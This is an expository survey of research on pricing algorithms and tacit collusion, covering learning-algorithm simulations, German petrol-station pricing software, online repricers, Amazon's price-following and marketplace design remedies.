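The same error can arise in programs that assume nothing about the shape of demand. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, used a bandit algorithm, which treats each price like a slot machine with an unknown average payout and decides how often to try each one. Theirs was a version of the upper confidence bound method. In its basic form, the method gives each price a score,

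average past profit + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of periods so far and n is how often the program has tried that price. It charges the price with the highest score, so it returns to a neglected price once the second term has grown large enough. A monopolist who uses this method will eventually find the best price.

Hansen and colleagues simulated two pricing algorithms in a market where each seller's demand is 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, with p its own price and r its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 0.80. Each algorithm chose among 91 prices for two million periods without observing the other's price. When random noise in profits was heavy, final prices were statistically indistinguishable from 0.40, but with little noise they were indistinguishable from 0.80. The two sellers ended within a cent of each other in 69% of simulations with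 little noise, compared with 3% under heavy noise.

The programs choose at random only to break ties. When there is little noise, two identical programs with similar records tend to try the same prices at the same time, so they rarely collect data on what undercutting would earn. Heavy noise gives them different records, and their price choices diverge. Hansen and colleagues point out that a seller with only its own data cannot distinguish a change in the rival's price from random variation in demand.

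Two further simulations support this explanation. When both sellers used a program that picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the best average result, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller copied the other's price, prices were at the monopoly level regardless of noise. An investigator could measure the noise in a real market's demand. But the two sellers used the same program, and it is much less clear that different programs would synchronise so well.

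### Coupled learners and outdated estimates

Random experiments by pricing programs do not always keep prices competitive. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learning programs that experiment independently and at random but do not remember past prices, so they cannot learn to retaliate. In one example, two sellers with no costs can each charge either 0.5 or 2. The total quantity sold is 3 minus the lower price. Buyers purchase all of it from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each seller therefore earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, that seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing.

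| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging 0.5 earns more whatever the rival does, yet two of these programs can spend most of their time at 2.

While both programs charge 2, each one's estimate for that price stays near 1. Each occasionally tries 0.5 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.5 slowly rises until one program switches. The other then earns nothing at 2, so its estimate for 2 drops quickly and it switches too. With both charging 0.5, each earns only 0.625, and the estimates for 0.5 fall. The estimates for 2 barely change because the programs now rarely try that price, so they still largely reflect the period when both charged it. Before long the estimates for 2 are higher again, and both programs return to that price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

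To prevent this kind of collusion, the programs may have to experiment far more than designers would like. In a related game, each of two players has $2 to keep or put into a shared pool, which grows by 80% before the players split it equally. Keeping the money always earns a player 20 cents more than contributing it. But if the two programs start with identical estimates, they can keep contributing most of the time unless each chooses at random in at least two-thirds of rounds. Researchers typically have programs choose at random in 10% of rounds or fewer.

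One possible reason 1% was enough for Hansen and colleagues is that their programs averaged all past profits, whereas Q-learning gives recent results more weight. With Q-learning, a brief spell of low profits can push down the estimate for the current price while the other estimate stays out of date.

Coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same rate, including those it did not charge. When both sellers charge 2, such a program calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25 and switches. Once both charge 0.5, it calculates that 2 would have earned nothing, so it has no reason to go back. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found the same contrast in simulations, published in 2022, of two sellers choosing among 100 prices. Banchio and Mantegazza report that prices in those simulations were above the competitive level when the programs learned only from the price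 they had charged, and competitive when they also learned from the prices they had not charged. Banchio and Mantegazza then proved that programs of the second type, if they experiment only a little, can settle only on competitive prices in this market.

A program needs to know how demand responds to prices, and usually what the rival charged, to calculate what another price would have earned. Information about rivals' prices lowers prices in this case, although it helps sellers sustain tacit collusion in others. A rule that kept this information out of pricing software could therefore help buyers in one market and hurt them in another. The operator of an automated marketplace might do better to tell the programs what other prices would have earned, and Banchio and Mantegazza calculate the minimum feedback needed.

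### A learner with no regret

If high prices come from poor learning, a program with a proven guarantee of good learning ought to remove them. The usual guarantee concerns regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging the best single price in every period, taking the rival's prices as given. Over T periods,

regret = max over p of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ),

where u is the seller's profit in one period and pₜ and rₜ are the prices that the seller and its rival charged in period t. A no-regret program ensures that regret per period shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, suggests that this property could do for algorithms what the assumption of rationality has done for people in economic theory.

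A stricter guarantee, no swap regret, also requires that the seller would have gained almost nothing by replacing any one price with another, such as charging 0.7 every time it charged 0.8. Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024 that if both sellers' programs meet this standard, average prices become competitive.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines a market in which only one of two sellers, the learner, uses a no-regret program. In the main model, both sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce. Each period, buyers purchase one unit in total from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. The competitive price is close to 0. The learner's rival draws each price at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the learner.

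Suppose the rival picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A learner that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it settles near 0.5 and earns 0.25. The rival undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, even though neither seller has threatened the other.

The rival can do better by charging high prices more often. Its best strategy is roughly to choose prices at random, with a probability of 0.37/p of charging more than p, for every p from 0.37 up to 1. The learner then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average at any price in that range, and a slight change in the rival's odds is enough to make it charge almost 1. The rival undercuts it about 63% of the time and also earns 0.37 on average, so buyers pay an average of about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated these profits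 numerically for lists of up to 200 prices.

If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its program. The rival sets prices by fixed odds and ignores the learner, so the learner can do no better than respond to those odds, which it already does. The rival cannot improve either, because no strategy earns noticeably more against such a learner than the best fixed odds. The programs that produce the high prices therefore form a Nash equilibrium, which is not the case when high prices come from misjudged demand or coupling.

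The general theorem covers any no-regret learner and any rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, so the rival does not need to find the best odds. But the average price that the proof guarantees is only about 1% of the monopoly price, a weaker result than in this example. A version of the theorem also holds when the seller with the higher price keeps some customers, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price differences.

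It is also debatable whether threats are absent. When the learner charges almost 1, the rival could take every sale by always charging slightly less. It would profit for a while, but then the learner would lower its price too. The learner's ability to adapt therefore deters the rival somewhat as a threat would, although its programmer never wrote a threat into it and any competent learning program would respond similarly.

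### When one seller switches to a better program

Firms replace their software, so high prices that depend on a mistake may not last. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) compare "oblivious" sellers, who leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates, with "informed" sellers, who include them. Demand is noisy, and all sellers make small random changes to their prices to keep learning.

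If oblivious sellers gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle at many different levels. In simulations of two sellers whose experiments faded at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. But when one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller that experiments more learns how sensitive its demand is to price, while the other generally keeps losing profit because it misjudges its own. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller will therefore try to experiment more than its rivals, until all of them experiment permanently and prices become competitive. An informed seller can reach the competitive price without experimenting permanently, so it earns more than an oblivious one. They conclude that every seller should choose to be informed, and that high prices among oblivious sellers are better described as failures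 to learn than as collusion.

That conclusion depends on oblivious sellers experimenting forever. The profit they lose by experimenting may be too small to make them change their software. In the two-seller market, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduce a seller's profit by 0.0025 per period, or about 0.6% of its competitive profit, a loss few managers would notice.

The incentive also differs if both sellers have already reached a price of 1. A seller that switches to an informed program can cut its price to 0.75 and earn 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Its rival's sales then fall, the rival's estimates change, and if prices end up competitive, both earn 0.444, which leaves the seller that switched worse off than before. A firm that judges software by a few weeks' trial would probably switch, but one that looks several years ahead might not. Hansen and colleagues therefore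 suggest that firms may have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

Switching to a program that updates all its estimates equally would also end coupling. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, in games like theirs where one action is always best, such a program learns that action whatever program the rival uses. In the market with two prices, the first seller to switch would earn 1.25 instead of 1 until its rival also moved to the low price, and 0.625 after that.

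When one seller uses a no-swap-regret learning algorithm and its rival draws prices at random from a fixed probability distribution, neither seller has a reason to change algorithms unless the other does. If the rival also adopted a no-swap-regret algorithm, average prices would fall to the competitive level and both sellers would lose nearly all their profit.

### What an investigator could find

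For the Q-learning sellers, the main evidence of collusion was that a forced price cut set off a price war. The same test would find nothing wrong with sellers who misjudge demand. Suppose both charge 1 and an investigator makes one of them charge 0.75 for a single period. The other sells 0.375 units instead of 0.5, but this is only one odd data point in a long history, so it hardly changes its price. Reading the code would not reveal the problem either, since it contains only a routine for fitting a line.

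An investigator could look for regret instead. A seller that charges 1 in that market forgoes 0.0625 per period, an eighth of its profit, and someone with a good estimate of demand could detect this. Hartline and the two students have devised a test for swap regret that doesn't require seeing a program's code. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline proposes banning every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property. He accepts that this would not prevent all bad outcomes when the permitted algorithms compete with people.

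In the market modeled by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, such a ban would catch the rival, not the learner. The rival would fail the test because, with the learner charging almost 1, it could apparently have earned almost 1 instead of 0.37, even though it is already using its most profitable strategy. To an outsider, the rival just seems to set its prices at random. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Aaron Roth, a co-author of the paper, told Quanta Magazine, adding that this has not historically been illegal.

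Researchers disagree about whether to call these cases collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, which would exclude all of them. Banchio and Mantegazza apply it to coupling, because the results look the same as those of colluding sellers who cannot observe each other perfectly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to expand. Hartline replies that collusion requires two parties, and that a single seller must have some way of not colluding.

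The word "collusion" fits poorly when a seller charges a high price because it has misjudged demand, since a seller who understood its own demand would see an immediate gain from cutting its price. The word fits better when a firm knows its rivals' prices and deliberately leaves them out of its model, expecting the others to do the same. Both kinds of firm could run identical software and charge identical prices, so an investigator would need evidence of why the firm chose the software, such as internal messages from the time.

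## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Simulations cannot show whether pricing software makes real customers pay more. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the first field study of the software's widespread use, examined German petrol stations. It found that margins, measured as the price before tax minus the wholesale price of the fuel, rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had a local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

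### A market where every price is public

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The data goes to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems so that drivers can find the cheapest station. The authorities introduced the system partly because they feared tacit collusion. But the same data lets a station's software detect a rival's price cut almost at once, so stations cannot discount secretly.

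Prices at German petrol stations changed an average of 22 times a day before a reform in April 2026, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a briefing from the German parliament's research service.

According to the trade press, software that could handle this became widely available in Germany in 2017. An early draft of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes PriceCast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems. The software trains on a station's past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then sets prices and learns from the resulting sales. An owner can set a minimum price or have the software protect market share instead of maximising profit. Kalibrate, a British company, sells a similar product.

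### Working out who had adopted the software

No public record shows which stations bought pricing software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Two of them describe the final method in a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They used four markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's price change
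- how its prices responded to sudden changes in the price of crude oil
- how its prices responded to local weather.

For each marker, the researchers compared a station's behaviour before and after every possible week and picked the week with the sharpest break. Because a station might change one habit for many reasons, such as a new manager, they counted it as an adopter only if the sharpest breaks in at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017. Vendors' promotional material suggests that the software became widely available at that time.

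The timing of the changes is better evidence than the 20% figure. Every station has a week in which each of the four markers changed most sharply, even if its behaviour hardly changed. If those weeks fell at random over three years, roughly a quarter of stations would have two of them within four weeks of each other, but the weeks would not cluster in one summer.

Another risk of using response speed as a marker is that a station without the software may start changing its price faster simply because its rival now does. The test could then count both as adopters. Assad and colleagues considered this in the 2020 draft and found many two-station markets with only one apparent adopter, so the error does not always occur.

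### Why the brand's decision helps

Comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the effect of the software. A capable manager might buy it and also raise margins in other ways, while a struggling station might buy it because a new competitor has taken its customers. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but is otherwise unrelated to the station's margin.

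Assad and colleagues used the decision by a station's brand to adopt pricing software. Brands such as Aral and Shell may subsidise new technology at their stations, as brands did with electronic payment. A decision made at headquarters should not depend on the manager of any one station. Headquarters' decisions were not public either, so the researchers substituted the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted the software.

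Suppose 70% of brand A's stations adopt the software but only 20% of brand B's, and margins rise by 0.5 cents a litre more at A than at B. If the brands are otherwise alike, the 50-point gap in adoption caused the 0.5-cent difference, so adoption raises a station's margin by 0.5/0.5 = 1 cent a litre. Because the calculation compares whole brands, particular managers' reasons for buying the software don't bias the estimate.

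The brands may differ in other ways, though. A brand that paid for software in 2017 might also have adopted a new pricing policy that year. As a check, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the quality of local broadband instead in a later draft, since the software needs a fast connection and broadband has little to do with how well someone runs a petrol station. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

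Mislabelled stations can also make the software's effect look larger than it is. If 80% of A's stations and 10% of B's had really adopted the software, the gap in adoption would be 70 points. Dividing the 0.5-cent difference between A and B by 0.7 would then give an effect of about 0.7 cents.

### Where margins rose

Clark and Ershov report that adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local competitor, which counts against some harmless explanations. If the software only predicted demand better or tracked wholesale costs more closely, it should have raised margins at those stations too. In the 2021 draft, which treated a station as a monopolist if it was the only one in its postcode, the highest prices at such stations fell after adoption.

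In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted pricing software than where none had. Margins were no higher where only some had adopted it. Clark and Ershov note that earlier studies found similar increases when petrol stations coordinated their prices.

The 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

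The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Both drafts used three markers instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. In the 2020 draft, margins rose by 12% on average and by nearly 30% in two-station markets, while in the 2021 draft they rose by 9% and 38%. The abstract of Ershov's talk at MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, also gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. In both drafts and the published study, however, margins in the smallest markets rose only when every station adopted.

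### Matching cuts but not rises

Once all the stations in a small market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but its response to price rises did not change. In the 2021 draft, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. One would expect this if both stations' software had learned that undercutting was no longer profitable.

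Part of this finding follows from the method, because response speed was one of the markers used to identify adopters. But a general increase in speed would also have shown up after price rises, so the difference between responses to price cuts and price rises is more informative.

Matching a price cut is also a milder response than that of the simulated Q-learning sellers, which sometimes undercut the seller that had lowered its price first. A station whose cut is only matched loses some margin but does not face a price war.

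Margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues took the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, because simulated programs also take a long time to do so. The comparison is loose, because a station that changes its price 22 times a day makes about 8,000 changes in a year, roughly a hundredth of what the Q-learning sellers needed. Either the stations' software learned much faster, perhaps because it had trained on past data, or something else caused the delay. For example, managers might have needed months to trust the software and relax the limits they had set, or the supplier might have updated it. The draft's data ended in December 2018, about 18 months after the main wave of adoption, so only the last six months or so could show the increase.

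It remains unclear whether the higher prices were an equilibrium. Rapid matching makes that plausible, but testing it would require sales figures for each station, which the price data does not include.

### Learning, matching or a shared supplier

The German evidence that automation weakened competition is fairly strong, but the evidence about how it did so is much weaker. The software may have learned tacit collusion, but there are at least two other possible explanations. A programmer or station owner may have written a rule that matches every price cut, which would need no learning. Or rival stations may have bought from the same supplier, whose software could pool their data or make similar choices for both. Clark and Ershov say that researchers could not observe which software each station used, and the study used price data and did not examine the programs.

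Each explanation predicts something different.

| | When margins should rise | If rivals use different suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tacit collusion | After a period of learning | They can still rise, but the programs may fail to coordinate |
| A rule that matches every cut | Soon after both stations switch it on | They still rise |
| A shared supplier | At once if it pools data, later if the programs have to learn | The increase disappears |

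The year's delay is evidence for learning rather than a fixed rule, subject to the reservations above. To test the role of suppliers, Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that stations use. If margins rose only where rivals shared a supplier, neither independent learning nor independent matching would explain the rise well.

They also suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. A regulator could cut the simulated rival's price and watch the response, then repeat the test with an untrained copy. If both copies matched the cut, someone had probably written that rule into the program. If only the trained copy did, the program had learned to match, though the regulator would still have to check whether matching kept prices high.

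Drivers pay the same extra amount in each case, but who is to blame differs. Whoever wrote a matching rule may or may not have foreseen its effect on prices. A supplier that pools competitors' confidential data can hardly claim to be unaware of it. With independent learning, perhaps nobody intended or expected the result. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands, and note that a firm that decides on its own to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most countries.

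### Newer evidence from fuel markets

Petrol sellers can coordinate prices without talking to each other or using software that has learned to coordinate. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a study of Melbourne, where retailers shared price data through a common platform. By watching this data, they achieved results similar to those of Australian petrol cartels in the 1990s, which had needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate. The dominant retailer let a smaller one delay its response, but when the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer ended the usual price cycle and in one case sold below wholesale cost for four weeks. David Byrne, one of the researchers, said that rich information sharing might lead firms to new equilibria even without algorithms. If so, Germany's public price data may have mattered as much as the software,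 although the data had been available for about four years before the software spread.

Norway's competition authority has a similar concern. In September 2026, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Konkurransetilsynet* (2026) reported that the authority believes the large station chains tacitly coordinate price rises by following each other's prices. Prices typically jump once or twice a week and then gradually fall together. The authority had not finished its analysis. The industry association rejected the criticism and said competition was strong.

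On 1 April 2026, during the energy crisis that followed the Iran war, Germany limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while still letting them cut prices at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026), an evaluation published by the research institute ZEW, found that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre, more than the 3.2 cents in the 2021 draft on pricing software. Diesel margins did not change significantly. Petrol margins may have risen because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until the next day, which makes cutting riskier. The rule also left stations free to match each other's cuts immediately, a behaviour that became more common with the software. However, the evaluation came out in the same month as the reform, so it covers only the first few weeks of an unusual period.

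The most direct challenge to fuel-pricing software is a lawsuit that three California drivers filed in June 2026 against Kalibrate and about a dozen fuel retailers, including Marathon, BP and Walmart. As Rico (2026) reports in *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*, the complaint alleges that stations gave Kalibrate sensitive data on their costs and sales, and that the software discouraged them from undercutting competitors by warning of a "downward spiral". It also alleges that a "restoration" tool helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at about the same time.

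The plaintiffs cite research that found average price increases of about 6 cents a gallon (1.6 cents a litre) with such software, and up to 30 cents a gallon in markets where many stations use it. This resembles the German pattern, but the plaintiffs allege that the stations shared a supplier whose tool was designed to raise their prices together. If the allegations are true, blame would be much easier to assign than in Germany.

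These remain allegations, and Kalibrate told the Los Angeles Times that it disagrees with them and provides lawful technology (McGlinchy, 2026, *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*). The case will test a 2025 change to California's antitrust law, which clarified that competitors could be price-fixing if they use pricing software that leads them to charge a common price, even if they never communicate directly. The case may also reveal what the German price data could not, including which stations shared data and how the software used it.

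## Automatic repricing by online sellers

The price records of German petrol stations did not reveal what the stations' software was doing. Many online sellers use repricers with much simpler rules, such as staying a cent below the cheapest rival. These rules involve no learning and no threat of retaliation against rivals. They can still raise prices, by a few per cent in one group of retailers and to $23.7 million for one out-of-print textbook.

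### Why a slow seller stops undercutting a fast one

In the two-seller market, where q = 1 − p + 0.5r, both sellers charge 0.667 when each takes the other's price as given. Suppose one of them can change its price only once a week, while its rival can respond within minutes. Whatever the slower seller charges, the faster one will charge its best reply, 0.5 + 0.25p, before many customers have arrived. The slower seller's sales are therefore

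q = 1 − p + 0.5(0.5 + 0.25p) = 1.25 − 0.875p.

A price cut of 0.1 now gains the slower seller only 0.0875 units of sales instead of 0.1, because the faster seller will cut its price too. The slower seller's profit, p(1.25 − 0.875p), is highest at a price of 0.714, and the faster seller responds with a price of 0.679. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, prove that both prices rise in this way whenever the products are substitutes and each seller's best response to a rival's higher price is to raise its own.

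The slower seller charges more even if the faster seller doesn't respond at once. If α is the share of the week's customers who arrive after the faster seller has had a chance to respond, the slower seller charges 10/(15 − α). When the faster seller reprices daily, α is 6/7 and the slower seller charges 0.707, which is most of the way from 0.667 (no response that week) to 0.714 (an immediate response).

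Each seller is charging its most profitable price given how the other responds, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The difference in speed can also last, because if the slower seller bought equally fast software, both prices would return to 0.667 and its own profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444. This incentive to stay slow is tiny, but it grows when customers switch sellers more readily. In an example from Brown and MacKay, one of two fast firms would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slower one, even though its rival would gain more from the change.

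Prices can be even higher if both sellers reprice quickly and each uses a fixed rule based on the other's price. Suppose each charges 0.2 plus seven-ninths of its rival's price. Both prices then settle at 0.9. If one seller charged any price p, its rival would charge 0.2 + 7p/9. The first seller would then sell 1.1 − 0.611p, and its profit would be highest at p = 0.9, so neither seller can gain by changing its rule while the other keeps its own.

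| | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, prices set together | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| One seller always responds | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.850 |
| Both fast, each follows the other's price | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.605 |

These rules need no memory and involve no price war. An outsider without detailed knowledge of demand could not tell them from ordinary competitive responses. But Brown and MacKay also prove that rules of this form can support almost any pair of prices, including very low ones. They expect high prices mainly because firms normally raise their prices when rivals do. In their simulations, firms that experimented with such rules and kept the profitable ones tended to end up with prices above the competitive level.

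### Allergy drugs at five retailers

Brown and MacKay recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy drugs on the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They report the results without saying which retailer is which. Two of the five could change a price within the hour. One changed prices only in the early morning, and the other two only once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days.

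The fastest retailer was the cheapest. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more and the weekly ones about 30% more, which is the order the model predicts. However, the slow retailers might have charged more because their customers were more loyal. To allow for this, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the retailers' prices and their market shares, which they estimated from Google searches. They then calculated what all five would charge if they set their prices at the same time.

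In the October 2021 draft, unequal repricing speed raised average prices by 5.2% and the retailers' profits by 9.6%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4.1%. The fastest retailer's profit rose most, by 22%. If the effect were the same across all the personal care products these retailers sell online, buyers would lose about $300 million a year.

By the same calculation, if all five retailers had set prices at the same time, the most expensive would still have charged 36% more than the cheapest, so speed does not explain the gap between them, which is the most striking pattern in the data. The 5.2% figure also depends on the retailers competing as the model describes. A comparison of prices before and after a retailer sped up its repricing would be stronger evidence, but the study doesn't include one.

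Nobody in this account has done anything a competition authority would normally object to. The fast retailer undercuts its rivals, and the slow ones set the most profitable prices they can given that.

### Repricers that jump back up

Amazon often lists many sellers' offers for the same product on a single page. Most buyers take the offer in the "Buy Box", which usually goes to one of the cheapest sellers. A repricing program that stays a cent below the lowest rival price wins those buyers as long as rivals seldom change their prices. Buyers gained from this software at first. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using repricing programs cut their prices by 16.93%, and that market prices fell by 9.67%.

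When two programs undercut each other, they soon reach the lowest prices their owners allow. Repricing companies therefore added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price back to a high level. A rival's undercutting program then follows the price up, because it is set only to stay slightly cheaper. Musolff found that after one seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

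Suppose two sellers use repricing programs for a product that a monopolist would sell for $20. Whenever the price falls to $14, one seller's program jumps to $26, and the two programs then undercut each other a cent at a time until the next jump. The average price is $20, and half the time buyers pay more than a monopolist would charge. In Musolff's model, the average price over the cycle is also at the monopoly level.

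In that model, the cycle is an equilibrium in the settings sellers choose for their programs, not in individual prices. A seller that stopped resetting would be stuck at the cycle's lowest prices, and its rival already benefits from every price jump without making one. Klein's simulated price cycles were generally not an equilibrium.

The cycle is also Pareto-inferior, even when buyers are included in the comparison. Prices above $20 hurt buyers without earning the sellers more than lower prices would. If demand is linear and the two sellers share sales equally, a steady price of about $16.54 would give them the same average profit as the cycle and leave buyers better off. The sellers cannot hold a steady price with these programs, because one program would undercut the other.

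Musolff found that cycles were relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer, but the model suggests that they could become much more common. Resetting prices is also harder to excuse as an unforeseen side effect. Seller Snap, a repricing company, advertises that its software raises prices overnight and tracks whether competitors follow, which can lift the lowest price on a listing. The company designed the product to raise rivals' prices, although its customers have made no agreement with those rivals.

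### Amazon as a follower

Newer data suggest that Amazon itself helps price rises last. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* describes a 2026 working paper by Eunsun Kim. Kim recorded the prices of 216 products, including headphones and vacuum cleaners, about every two hours from November 2024 to June 2025. Amazon raised its price in roughly 10% of cases when no rival had just done so, but in more than 30% shortly after a rival's increase. In a stricter test, its response was about 3.5 times as large as that of the other major retailers as a group.

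When Amazon responded to a rival's price rise, it matched the new price to within a dollar or 1% about 40% of the time. Two weeks later, two-thirds of the rises that Amazon had matched were still in place, compared with about half of those it had not matched. A supplier's price increase could affect several retailers within hours and produce some of this pattern. Amazon may also have chosen to match the rises that would have lasted anyway.

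Matching a price rise is a stronger response than the one in the two-seller market, where the faster seller raises its price by only a quarter as much as the slower one. According to Kim, Amazon matches because most shoppers prefer it when prices are equal. Suppose headphones cost every retailer $80 and sell for $98, and Amazon gets 80% of shoppers at equal prices. A rival then raises its price to $109. If Amazon stays at $98, it wins every shopper and earns $18 from each. If it matches, it earns 0.8 × $29 = $23.20 per shopper, and the rival earns $5.80, up from $3.60 before. Amazon could earn still more for a few hours by charging $108, but the rival would then have little reason to raise its price again.

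Kim also simulated two Q-learning retailers, one of which drew more shoppers at equal prices and could respond more reliably. That retailer matched its rival's price rises more than 80% of the time, compared with about 15% when neither had an advantage. The rival had to learn that raising its price would be profitable, yet most of the extra profit went to the retailer that followed. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found a similar division of profit among sellers run by language models, where the model that pushed prices up earned less than the ones that priced just below it.

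In its antitrust case, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon used an internal algorithm called Project Nessie to raise its own prices when it expected others to follow. In Kim's data, others raised prices first and Amazon followed, though Kim takes no position on whether this amounts to collusion. The order matters for blame because an investigator who looked only for the retailer that moved first could miss the one that made the increase profitable.

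### The $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the page for about a week and worked out why (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

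One full round multiplied each price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

The price grew exponentially, by 26.8% a day, so after n daily rounds it was 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. It doubled in just under three days. Bordeebook's price rose from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, an increase equal to almost exactly eight rounds. At the same rate, a book listed at $135 would have reached that peak in 51 days.

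Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook probably had no copy and hoped its better customer ratings would bring in an order. It would then have to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin. Either rule would have produced an ordinary price against a rival with a fixed price.

Brown and MacKay point out in a footnote that the spiral was not an equilibrium. No pair of prices above zero satisfies both rules, so the prices could not settle. The rules that held prices at 0.9 in the two-seller market also make each price depend on the other, but any disturbance there dies out because a full round multiplies it by 7/9 × 7/9 ≈ 0.6. The incentives also differ, because a slow seller that charges 0.714 would lose profit by changing its price, while either bookseller could have done better by asking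 $100, since hardly anyone would pay millions for the book.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*), so someone had apparently corrected the price but not the rules. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral, so it looks more like an accident caused by careless settings than a structural problem. It also did little harm, because buyers could ignore the listing. Feedback loops in securities markets can do more damage because automated orders may execute at an absurd price before anyone notices it.

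### What a marketplace can do

A price cap would catch runaway listings but not a price that is 5% too high. To counter smaller overcharges, a marketplace can change which offers it shows buyers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show a seller to more buyers if it cuts its price. In their theoretical model, such rules can help buyers a great deal, even when the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

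In simulations by Johnson and colleagues, pricing programs were harder to discipline. If the marketplace favours whichever seller is cheapest today, programs can take turns being cheapest and still split the profits. Two repricers do something similar when they pass the Buy Box back and forth as prices fall after a reset. Johnson and colleagues found that the marketplace may have to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. For example, it could keep favouring a seller that cut its price even after a rival has matched the cut, so that the rival can't simply wait for its turn. More sophisticated rules of this sort lowered prices in the simulations, though a seller that charges the same as its favoured rival may well find them unfair.

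A marketplace also needs an incentive to lower prices. Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* simulates a platform that uses its own learning program to decide which products to promote. The platform prevented collusion among the sellers' programs when it earned a fee on each unit sold, but helped them collude when it took a share of the sellers' profits.

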